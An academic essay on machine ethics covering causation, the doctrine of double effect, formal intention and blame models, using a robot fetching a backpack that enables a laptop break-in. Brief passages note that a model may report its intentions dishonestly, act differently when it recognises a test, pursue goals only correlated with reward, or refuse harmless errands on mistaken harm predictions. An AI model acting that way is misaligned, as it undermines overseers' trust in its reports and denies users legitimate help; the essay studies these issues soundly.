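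An experiment by Knobe and Fraser shows that norms affect judgements about causation. An administrative assistant, who is allowed to take pens, and a professor, who is not, each take one from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist then has no pen when she needs one. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant, although the two acts contributed equally. When Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the difference was smaller, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When professors were also allowed to take pens, the order reversed, with 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant.

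An obvious objection is that causation should not depend on anyone's values. David Lewis dismissed picking out one cause among many as "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective, and that people name actual causes mainly to decide who is responsible or what to correct. This reasonably describes how people use the word "cause", but it creates a problem for a machine whose norm is "do not cause harm". The machine would have to know what causes harm before it could use that norm to decide what is normal, so it needs other norms, such as the one against taking things without the owner's consent.

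### Alice's free choice

Suppose there is no second robot and Alice gets into the laptop. The break-in required Pepper to fetch the backpack, Alice to be willing to try passwords, and one of her guesses to be correct. Pepper's errand is therefore a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1, even though Alice chose to try the passwords.

The ranking by normality makes the errand a weaker cause than Alice's attempt. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a lit match that ignites a cask of rum and destroys a ship. The loss ruins an insurance executive, who kills himself. The match leads to his death only if there is rum nearby, other flammable material, an insurance policy and an unstable executive, whereas the financial loss leads to it only if the executive is unstable. Similarly, Pepper's errand leads to a break-in only if Alice is willing and guesses correctly. Once she is trying passwords,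 she only has to guess correctly.

But this calculation does not depend on whether Alice chose freely. If a faulty program had tried the passwords automatically, the equations could be the same. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that a free and deliberate act by another person normally breaks the causal chain. On their view, Alice caused the break-in and Pepper only gave her the opportunity. People often talk this way, but it would not make fetching the backpack acceptable. In criminal law, complicity rules cover people who knowingly help with a crime, whether or not they caused it. A designer who accepts Hart and Honoré's view should therefore give Pepper a separate norm against helping others to do wrong.

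Alice's command is also part of the causal history. *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) uses the example of a captain who orders two riflemen to shoot a prisoner. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the order and both shots are causes of the death. In the psychological theories behind Mao and Gratch's own model, coercion can also shift some or all of the responsibility to the person who applies it. Nobody coerced Alice. Whether a command coerces Pepper depends on whether its designers gave it the ability to refuse.

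If the designers treat obeying the user as Pepper's normal behavior, the errand no longer counts as a cause of the break-in, because a situation in which Pepper refuses is then less normal than the real one and can't be used to satisfy AC2. To prevent this, the designers could rank situations by whether Pepper respects the owner's consent.

### Harm from refusing or standing by

Refusing can also lead to harm. Suppose Alice is having an asthma attack, her inhaler is in Bob's backpack, and Pepper refuses to fetch it. Alice would have been safe without the attack or with the inhaler, so both the attack and the refusal count as causes of the harm under the equations.

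Philosophers disagree about such cases. The standard example is a neighbour who does not water someone's flowers during hot weather, and the flowers die. Halpern and Hitchcock show that four positions in this debate correspond to different rankings of what is normal:

- Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes. This corresponds to a ranking in which not acting is always more normal than acting, so Pepper's refusal would not be a cause.
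- Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions are genuine causes. If fetching the inhaler is as normal as the absence of an attack, the refusal and the attack are equally good causes.
- Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary status. The refusal would be a cause, but a weaker one than the attack.
- Sarah McGrath makes the answer depend on what the agent was supposed to do. The refusal would be a cause if Pepper had a duty to help.

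The first position depends on a clear line between acting and not acting. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether somebody who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or has only failed to breathe. The line is also unclear for a robot, which may block a doorway by standing still. Under the second position, too many things count as causes. If Alice took the backpack herself, everyone in the office who could have stopped her would be a cause of the break-in. McGrath's position avoids this and suits a machine with explicit norms, though its designers must decide when it has a duty to intervene.

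"Normal" must not be defined only by frequency. Jonathan Livengood asked how people would judge a neighbour who failed to water the owner's flowers if the owner had asked her to do it but she was known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would see her failure as less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the owner who relied on her, even if she was no less to blame. By the same reasoning, if a robot refused most requests, its refusals would look normal and would seem to cause less of the resulting harm.

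### Where the causal model comes from

All these results depend on a suitable model. Halpern (2014) argues that there is not necessarily one right model, and that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which model to use. An event can be a cause only if an endogenous variable represents it. If Pepper's model has no variable for what Alice does with the laptop, Pepper cannot conclude that its errand led to a break-in. If its own action is an exogenous variable, it can never find that it caused anything. Mao and Gratch add that the equations are hard to obtain in practice, because most working systems contain nothing that directly corresponds to them.

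A language model could read a description of the scene and propose the variables and equations, and an ordinary program could then check AC1 to AC3. Most tests have instead asked models to judge the causes in short texts. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which models often reported a causal relation where there was none. If Pepper relied on such a model, it might refuse harmless errands because the model wrongly predicted that they would lead to harm.

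The survey also finds few tests of the reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals that AC2 requires. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, answered 92 per cent of the questions in one counterfactual test correctly. But a typical question describes one event and asks what would have happened without it. This is close to the but-for test, so a model could do well without being able to handle a backup cause.

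*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes CausalT3, a newer benchmark that covers these harder cases. Each item contains a short story and a causal claim, and the model has to decide whether the claim is valid. Some stories involve a backup cause, and others involve two events with a common cause. Because some of the claims are valid, a model cannot get a high score by doubting everything.

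Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a model can write correct equations for a new situation. The model might recognise the pattern of a familiar story, such as the one about Suzy and Billy, which philosophers have published many times. A more direct test would be to ask the model for its variables and equations, change something in the scene, and compare its predictions with what happens. Pepper could test some equations this way, for example by dropping a harmless errand to see whether the second robot takes over, but it could not safely test what Alice would do with Bob's laptop.

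## Whether the harm was intended

An agent can cause a harm without intending it. An agent intends its goals, which are the outcomes it wants for their own sake, and its means, which are the outcomes it brings about to reach those goals. A side effect is an outcome it foresees but does not intend. When a dentist drills a tooth, the healthy tooth is the goal, the hole is a means, and the noise is a side effect.

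The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* uses two bomber pilots to illustrate why it matters morally whether harm is intended. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people condemn the terror bomber but think the tactical bomber may act permissibly.

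One reason to treat the two bombers differently is that intentions guide what an agent does next. If the civilians move to a shelter, only the terror bomber has a reason to bomb it. Thomas Aquinas, who introduced the doctrine in the thirteenth century, may have had a similar thought about self-defence. Someone who aims only to save his own life has no reason to use more force than he needs, but someone who aims to kill may use more.

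### The four conditions

The doctrine of double effect states when an agent may do something that has both a good and a bad effect. The encyclopedia quotes a traditional Catholic version with four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if it could get the good effect without it.
3. The good effect comes from the act and not from the bad effect.
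4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one seems to meet the conditions. Pushing a man in front of the trolley fails the third condition, because the collision that kills him is what stops the trolley. Many modern versions also require the agent to minimise the harm. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept some extra risk to themselves to spare civilians.

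The doctrine does not excuse every side effect. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the only aim is to relieve the pain. Using harm as a means is not always wrong either, since surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. Some secular versions require only a stronger justification for harm used as a means than for harm caused as a side effect.

### Objections and replies

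Consequentialists may deny that the distinction matters, since the civilians die in both bombings. Other critics accept that intentions can matter but doubt that anyone can draw the line reliably. Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says that he needs the civilians only to appear dead until the war is over, so their actual deaths are a side effect. *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, an essay in the magazine First Things, maintains that people intend whatever means they choose. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whether the bomber's means is the deaths or only the appearance of them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the encyclopedia it has no clear solution.

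Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose. The terror bomber does, even if he says he doesn't need them dead. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade also uses a person's body, his own, to protect others, and defenders of the doctrine usually want to count his death as a side effect. Quinn could reply that he doesn't forbid such acts but only requires a greater benefit to justify them. The soldier's act may then be permissible, but the distinction between means and side effects no longer explains why.

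T. M. Scanlon argues that an agent's intentions do not make an otherwise permissible act wrong, although they may show a fault in the agent's reasoning. If an attack on a weapons factory is justified, it does not become unjustified because the pilot is glad to kill civilians. This is persuasive for a single act, but a designer has to consider all the situations a machine may face. A machine that aims at harm will look for other ways to cause it when circumstances change.

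Critics also say that moral judgments in these cases depend mostly on more specific principles. The international rules of war require attackers to take precautions and to give warnings where circumstances permit, and neither duty follows from the four conditions. A common medical example, which uses the doctrine to defend painkillers that hasten a dying patient's death, rests on a factual mistake, because studies have found that opioids rarely hasten death when doctors administer them properly.

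### Intention as a test of what the agent would have chosen

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention using structural causal models and add the agent's probabilities and a utility function that gives a value to each complete outcome. They assume the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had its act been unable to affect that outcome.

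The exact definition compares the act a with a reference set of alternatives, REF(a). EU(a) is the expected utility of a. EU(b, O′ fixed) is the expected utility of an alternative b if the variables in O′ keep the values they would have had under a. The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if some set O′ contains all of O and meets two conditions:

- EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(b, O′ fixed) for any b in REF(a).
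- No smaller part of O′ meets the first condition.

O′ is a smallest set of results that would leave the agent with no reason to prefer a if it could have them anyway.

To apply this to the trolley, let each death count as −1. Pulling the lever has a utility of −1, and the only alternative, doing nothing, normally has a utility of −5.

| Fixed as if the agent had pulled the lever | Result of doing nothing | Utility |
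|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five die | −5 |
| The fate of the one | Six die | −6 |
| The fate of the five | Nobody dies | 0 |
| The fate of all six | One dies | −1 |

If the five would survive anyway, doing nothing is better than pulling the lever, so the agent intends to affect their fate. If the one would die anyway, the agent would still have a reason to pull. Fixing everybody's fate would remove that reason, but fixing the fate of the five is enough, so the death of the one is a side effect.

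Under a further definition, an agent intends a particular result if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the result possible, and expects no other possible result to be better. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that when success is unlikely, people tend to say the agent "hopes" for the result.

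O′ can be larger than O because an agent may have several sufficient reasons for the same act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway. Only fixing both deaths removes his reason, so he intends both.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. In another of their examples, someone can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and any rescue lowers his utility by 1. He saves George, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5. Under the definition, he intends to protect his shoes only if saving George is compared with saving Tom and Jim as well as with doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest including the morally best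 option in the reference set.

Closeness is still a difficulty in a version of the trolley problem where the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops before it reaches the five only if it hits the man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death, but if a single variable represents his death and also stops the trolley, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the simpler model suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Their account makes explicit that the agent's intention depends on how the modeller describes the case, but it does not determine which model a robot should have.

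The test may take a lot of computation because it has to consider sets of outcomes and all their subsets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that the general problem is as hard as finding causes under the early Halpern-Pearl definition, but it becomes tractable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

### A theorem prover for double effect

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes the doctrine in a language called the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is the event calculus, a logic of how events start and end "fluents", or facts that can change over time. The language adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ be true.

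Ordinary first-order logic can go wrong with statements about mental states. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe is the owner or the killer. If a program treats knowledge as an ordinary relation, it can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly prove that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The researchers' theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each statement about a mental state with a single symbol before it applies ordinary logic, so that it cannot substitute terms inside the statement.

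An act passes their version of the doctrine if it meets these conditions up to a chosen time horizon H:

- F1: The act is not forbidden.
- F2: Its net utility is greater than a positive threshold γ. The sum is Σ [Σ μ(f, y) for fluents the act starts − Σ μ(f, y) for fluents it ends], where μ is the utility of fluent f at time y and the outer sum covers every moment from the next one to H.
- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect.
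- F3b: The prover cannot derive that the agent intends any bad effect.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

A fifth condition is that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. This requires reasoning about hypothetical alternatives, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left the condition for later work.

To test F4, the prover removes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the later good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. The prover ran this test on two trolley cases, each with two people on the main track. In the first, the agent could use a switch to divert the trolley towards a third person. In the second, the agent could push that person in front of it. Each death had a utility of −1, γ was 0.5, and the two cases needed 39 and 38 logical statements.

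With the third person removed, the switch still saves the two, but pushing does not, because nothing is there to stop the trolley. The prover found that switching met F4 in 0.49 seconds and that pushing did not in 0.055 seconds. Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases took another 0.57 seconds, and a separate simulation of events helped calculate F2.

The researchers supplied the obligation to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus derived an intention from it because the agent believed it had that obligation. The prover therefore did not discover the agent's intention. F3b is also a weak safeguard, since an agent passes if nobody has recorded its bad intention. The result shows that a program can apply these conditions consistently and quickly to small cases that someone has already described.

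### Whether Pepper intends the break-in

In the backpack case from Hanson and colleagues, whether Pepper intended the harm depends on what it values. To use invented numbers, an obedient design might assign 10 to delivering the backpack, while a helpful design might assign 10 to Alice having a computer to use. Both designs assign −4 to the break-in and expect it to happen if Alice gets the backpack, so for both, fetching it has a utility of 6 and refusing has a utility of 0.

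| | Obedient Pepper | Helpful Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of fetching | 6 | 6 |
| Utility of refusing if the break-in happens anyway | −4 | 6 |
| The break-in is | a side effect | a means |

If the break-in were going to happen anyway, the obedient Pepper would still fetch the backpack, because it wants to carry out the command. The helpful Pepper would have no reason to, because Alice would get her computer either way. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the helpful Pepper therefore intends the break-in, even though it dislikes it. Designers often want an assistant to serve the purpose behind a request instead of its literal wording, but such an assistant may also adopt the user's wrongful means. Only Alice would intend the break-in if Pepper did not foresee it, for instance because she had not said why she wanted the backpack.

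The result of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means depends here on how the designer describes the bad effect. If it is "Alice has broken into Bob's laptop", the prover removes every statement about Alice, including her command. It can then no longer derive that Pepper has carried out her command, so even the obedient Pepper appears to use the break-in as a means. If the bad effect is "the laptop is unlocked", the prover removes only statements about the laptop, and the break-in becomes a side effect. The researchers acknowledge that their test becomes unintuitive when the effects share objects.

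Even if the break-in is only a side effect, the doctrine does not permit the errand. Taking Bob's backpack without his consent is already wrong, and obeying Alice is not important enough to justify the intrusion. Pepper could also offer to fetch Alice's own computer instead. So a robot that obeys may truthfully say it did not intend the harm and still have no justification.

### What intention refers to in a machine

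Intended harm is easiest to identify in a classical planner. Its user gives it an explicit goal, and its plan lists what each action requires and changes, so an inspector can read the goal directly and search the plan for the means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest counting an effect as a means if one action in the plan needs it and a later action produces the good effect. This test is too broad because the two actions may be unrelated.

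A system that maximises reward may have no separate goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose breaking its description of the world into variables, giving each a value, and adding explicit goal states. They argue that utility alone does not determine intention. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. In another example, two self-driving cars with the same utility function must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One does so to spare the person and the other because it has learned to like killing dogs, so only the second intends the harm.

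Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner nevertheless calculate intention from utilities and probabilities. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they define utility differently. Their utility function describes what the agent wants, so the car that likes killing dogs would have a different one. In the example of the cars, utility measures how good the outcomes are, and the car's own preferences are extra information.

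The developers of a trained policy, a learned rule that selects actions, may not have written down either kind of utility. The reward used in training is evidence of what the policy aims at, but the policy may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Developers can run a version of the counterfactual test on its behaviour. They could simulate a case where Bob's laptop is already open to Alice and see whether Pepper still fetches the backpack. If it does, under many variations, it probably does not aim at the break-in. This approach fits Dennett's intentional stance and treats an intention as a stable pattern in what the system would do.

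A language model can also describe its intentions, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that anyone who relies on such descriptions is trusting the system to report its internal states honestly. An instruction such as "obey the user" shows what the developers asked for, but the model may be pursuing something else. Behavioural tests are therefore useful for language models too, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

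### The Knobe effect

People's judgements of intention do not follow these definitions closely. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The program goes ahead and harms the environment as predicted. In half the stories, Knobe changed "harm" to "help".

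When the program harmed the environment, 82 per cent of participants said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

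*The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides the explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not. The concept may itself be partly moral, as Knobe's results seem to suggest. Or people may know that the harm was only a side effect but avoid saying "not intentionally" because it would sound like an excuse. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman defended a view of the second kind. In reply, Knobe notes that they accept his finding about how people use the word "intentionally", so they disagree about what that use shows.

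This effect is a problem for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a harm intended because they already disapprove of the act, they cannot then explain why the act is wrong by saying that the harm was intended. The encyclopedia's example is an agent who diverts a trolley towards a worker to save a rare wildflower. Someone may say that this agent intended the worker's death, yet call the same death a side effect when the diversion saves five people.

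### A similar bias in language models

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for the Knobe effect in open language models. They gave each model 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was. Each model answered every scenario 283 times. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further (fine-tuned) to follow instructions and suit human preferences.

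The table shows the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, after the best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | Not tested |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios, with a gap of 3.15. Gemma's gaps were larger, and the other two models' gaps were about half as large. Raimondi and colleagues treat the human figure only as a rough reference. They conclude that fine-tuning produces most of the bias. However, pretrained models may be poor at answering questions and give numbers that hardly depend on the story. If so, fine-tuning may only have made an existing tendency visible.

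The researchers then tried to locate the bias within the series of layers through which a language model processes text. The fine-tuned models' internal activity differed most between harmful and beneficial scenarios in the middle and later layers. For the intervention, the researchers ran a scenario through the pretrained model up to one layer, inserted the resulting activity into the fine-tuned model at the same layer, and let the fine-tuned model finish. They repeated this for every layer, and the last column of the table gives the lowest gap they found for each model.

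This is weaker evidence for a single "critical" layer than it may seem. The procedure, as the researchers describe it, replaces the combined result of all the earlier layers. It shows that the fine-tuned later layers do not produce the gap without the right input, but the bias could depend on many of the earlier layers. The near-zero figures are also the best of many attempts on the same scenarios.

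The researchers report that the intervention lowered scores on general tests by about 1 per cent. That is roughly true of the averages, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 55.9 to 46.1 per cent. The models are also small or fairly old, so the gaps may differ in size in current systems.

### Whether a machine should copy the bias

A machine that uses intention to decide whether an act is permissible should not copy the Knobe effect. If Pepper classified every bad side effect as intended, any act with a foreseeable harm would violate the second condition of double effect. If it did so only for acts it already considered wrong, checking the intention would not change the verdict.

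In conversation, a machine may have reason to use "intentionally" as people do. If Pepper fetched the backpack and later said it had not helped the break-in "intentionally", many listeners would probably think it was making excuses, even if the break-in was not among its aims. A machine that interprets people's accusations must also allow for the possibility that "you did it intentionally" means "you knew and went ahead anyway". If the ordinary concept really is partly moral, people who speak this way are not making a mistake, although Knobe says that ordinary usage does not settle what is truly intentional.

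Michael Bratman's account of intention offers a way to do both, because on that account someone can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. Pepper could keep separate records of what it aimed at, what it used as a means and what it foresaw, and base its moral reasoning on these. When it talks to Alice or Bob, it could avoid the disputed word and say that it knew the backpack would help Alice get into the laptop.

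## How much blame an agent deserves

Blameworthiness is how much blame an agent deserves for an outcome, given what it believed and what it could have done instead. For example, Pepper may deserve some blame for the break-in even if it did not intend it, because it knew Alice's plan and could have refused.

Blame is directed at agents, whereas wrongness is a property of acts. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, add that people can call an act wrong without saying why, but someone who blames a person must be able to give grounds, such as what she knew or could have done. Blame also differs from causal responsibility. If Alice had lied and said the backpack was hers, Pepper's errand would have contributed just as much to the break-in, but Pepper would deserve little or no blame. Legal liability differs from both, since a manufacturer may have to pay for the damage from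 a faulty product even if nobody at the company was careless. Because "responsibility" can refer to any of these, Malle and colleagues leave the word out of their theory.

Mao and Gratch point out that a model of blame may describe how people assign it, prescribe how they should, or reproduce the decisions of courts. Malle and colleagues' theory is descriptive, so evidence for it shows how people blame one another but does not settle how much blame anyone deserves.

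### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues call their theory the Path Model. It presents blame as the result of a series of questions:

1. Did an event violate a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? The norm must apply to the agent, and the agent must be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them.
3. Did the agent bring the event about intentionally?
4. If so, what were its reasons? Good reasons reduce blame, and selfish or vengeful ones increase it.
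5. If not, did the agent have an obligation to prevent the event, and the capacity to do so? Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as being physically able to stop it. An agent that lacked either the obligation or the capacity gets no blame.

Alice broke into the laptop intentionally, and wanting a computer does not justify it. If the break-in was only a side effect for Pepper, the fifth question applies. Pepper arguably had an obligation to protect Bob's privacy, it foresaw the break-in, and it could have refused. The result may differ if the event being judged is the taking of the backpack. Pepper did that intentionally, so its reason, that Alice told it to, matters. The Knobe effect complicates this further, because people who call the break-in intentional will also ask for Pepper's reasons for the break-in.

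People can skip questions when they already have the answers. Someone who sees a teenager bump into a stranger, briefly hold a wallet and run away knows at once that the act was intentional and had no good reason. People usually consider obligation before capacity, because a person's role often reveals her obligations, while her capacity depends on her knowledge, skills and opportunities. A program could save work the same way, by not simulating how Pepper might have prevented a harm that Pepper had no duty to prevent.

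Guglielmo and Malle tested the order in which people seek information about blame by describing a bad event to people and letting them ask anything to decide who was to blame. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked what or who caused it. Those who knew that an agent had caused it asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional asked for the agent's reasons. When the event was unintentional, people often asked whether the agent could have prevented it, but they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In another version, the researchers offered one kind of information at a time. People accepted the predicted kind most often and fastest, even with only two seconds to decide.

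Monroe and Malle tested whether people treat intentional and unintentional events differently. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident, and rated his blame. They then learned either that he could have prevented it or that he had a reason for doing it. They took longer to update their ratings after learning the reason, because it implied that he acted intentionally and they had to reconsider their assumption that it was an accident. The delay remained when most of the stories contained such a reversal, so surprise alone does not explain it.

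These results support the order reasonably well for people who lack information. They are weaker evidence about how people judge a complete story, and they come from the researchers who proposed the theory. The role of obligation also has little direct support, because most experiments use agents who obviously had an obligation. One exception is a 1986 review by Hamilton, who reported that people in higher positions have stronger obligations to prevent harm and receive more blame when it happens.

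### A formula for blameworthiness

The Path Model does not say how to calculate an amount of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a formula that compares what the agent did, a, with each alternative, a′. It starts with how much more likely the act made the harm:

δ = max(0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′))

It then reduces this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

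Here c is the expected cost of an action, such as effort, danger or distress, and N is a constant larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative action.

Suppose that a break-in has a probability of 0.6 if Pepper fetches the backpack and 0.1 if it refuses, since Alice may find another way to get the laptop. Refusing costs 20 and fetching costs nothing. The difference in probability is 0.5, so the blame for fetching is:

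- with N = 100: 0.5 × (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.4
- with N = 40: 0.5 × (40 − 20) / 40 = 0.25

Suppose Pepper could also have offered to collect Alice's own computer, at a cost of 5, which would have left a 0.2 chance of a break-in. Pepper's blame relative to this offer is 0.38 with N = 100 and 0.35 with N = 40. Its overall blameworthiness therefore stays at 0.4 with the larger N but rises from 0.25 to 0.35 with the smaller one, so the alternative that determines overall blameworthiness need not be the one that prevents the most harm.

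Blame can be calculated from probabilities other than the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may think a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities these people should have had. If Pepper carelessly put the risk from fetching at 0.2, its blame with N = 100 would be only 0.08 by its own estimate, instead of 0.4.

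Blame is also specific to an outcome. In one example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not save five of them, but it would reduce the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has some blame for the sixth death and none for the other five.

The formula leaves out intention and any good the act does. Under it, someone who diverts a trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the one death, whereas the Path Model would treat saving the five as a reason that reduces blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the score as only one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

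### What could justify a value of N

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N should depend on the situation, and that how much cost should reduce blame is "somewhat subjective". In the simple case with two options, a designer could set the degree of blame almost anywhere between 0 and 0.5 by choosing N. Pepper gets almost no blame if N is barely above 20, and the cost of refusing hardly reduces the blame if N is very large.

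N is easier to justify if we read it as the cost at which an alternative becomes too much to ask. If N is 100, Pepper would be fully excused only if refusing cost five times as much as it does. If N is 40, refusing would have to cost twice as much. The right limit plausibly depends on violation strength, because people should accept a greater burden to prevent a death than to protect the files on a laptop. The rest of the formula ignores how bad the harm is, so N would be a sensible place to include it.

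This reading conflicts with the requirement that N exceed every available cost. Suppose Pepper could also have hired a guard for the laptop at a cost of 500. N must then exceed 500. This raises Pepper's blame relative to refusing from 0.4 to more than 0.48, although nobody expected it to hire a guard. A designer could avoid this by fixing N first and treating any alternative that costs more than N as fully excused.

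A researcher could also estimate N from people's judgements. If people blame an agent 80 per cent as much when the alternative has a cost of 20 as when it has no cost, the formula implies that N is 100. It then predicts 60 per cent as much blame at a cost of 40, which the researcher could check. Even if the prediction held, the formula would only describe how people assign blame.

The cost also needs a justification. If it comes from Pepper's own utility function, a designer could lower Pepper's blame by assigning a low utility to refusing. Using the real burden on Alice and other people would prevent this, but the cost would then no longer be a cost to the agent.

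### Blame in a chain of command

Mao and Gratch's model covers several agents who give and receive orders. It applies rules to what the agents said and did to infer what each one knew, intended and was free to do. An order from a superior creates an obligation. If the subordinate accepts the order without showing willingness, the model infers coercion, and it assigns higher confidence to that inference if the subordinate objected first.

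The program begins by blaming whoever performed the harmful act. If a superior coerced that agent into causing the harm, the program moves the blame to the superior and repeats the check one level higher. The degree of responsibility is high if the blamed agent intended the harm, low if it did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The program multiplies the degree of responsibility by how bad the outcome was.

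An agent is coerced into an outcome only if every way of carrying out the order would produce it. If Alice tells Pepper to bring Bob's backpack, Pepper may have no way to obey without taking Bob's property. If she says "get me a computer", Pepper could bring one that belongs to the office, so the order does not excuse its choice of Bob's laptop.

To test the model, Mao and Gratch gave 48 people variations on Knobe's story about the chairman and the harmful program. People rated the blame of the chairman and the vice-president from 1 to 6, with these averages:

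| Version | Chairman | Vice-president |
|---|---|---|
| Neither foresaw the harm | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| Both foresaw it, and the chairman gave the order | 5.63 | 3.77 |
| The vice-president also preferred a harmless program | 5.63 | 3.23 |
| The chairman let the vice-president choose | 4.13 | 5.20 |

In every version, the model correctly predicted which of the two would get more blame. It also predicted people's answers about knowledge, intention and coercion fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.732, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The model and the participants agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether a line of the story was relevant to an answer. However, the model moves blame completely from one person to the other, while participants still gave the chairman a blame rating of 4.13 when he had left the choice to someone else.

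In a second test, 27 people judged a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. Without a commander, 19 people blamed all the marksmen. When a commander gave the order, most people blamed only him. The model predicted both results. When the marksmen could choose blanks or live bullets, people were split between blaming only those who chose bullets and blaming the commander as well, so the model was partly right. Mao and Gratch report that Chockler and Halpern's earlier measure of blame matched the majority only in the first case. This comparison seems harsh, because the earlier measure gives the commander a blame of 1 and each marksman only 0.1, and Mao and Gratch counted this as blaming all of them.

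The tests were small, and all the participants were staff or students, mostly from one university. Even if the model describes ordinary judgements well, it would be risky as a standard for Pepper. A robot that treats every user as a superior and never expresses willingness would count as coerced whenever it obeyed, so all the blame would pass to the user.

### Learning the model from data

Someone has to supply the probabilities and utilities in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, tried to learn them from records of decisions. Their program stores the probabilities in a diagram that it can query in time proportional to the diagram's size. The user can also rule out impossible situations, which left 180 out of about 8.4 million in a model of trolley problems with 23 yes-or-no variables. In the worst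 case, the time to calculate blame still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

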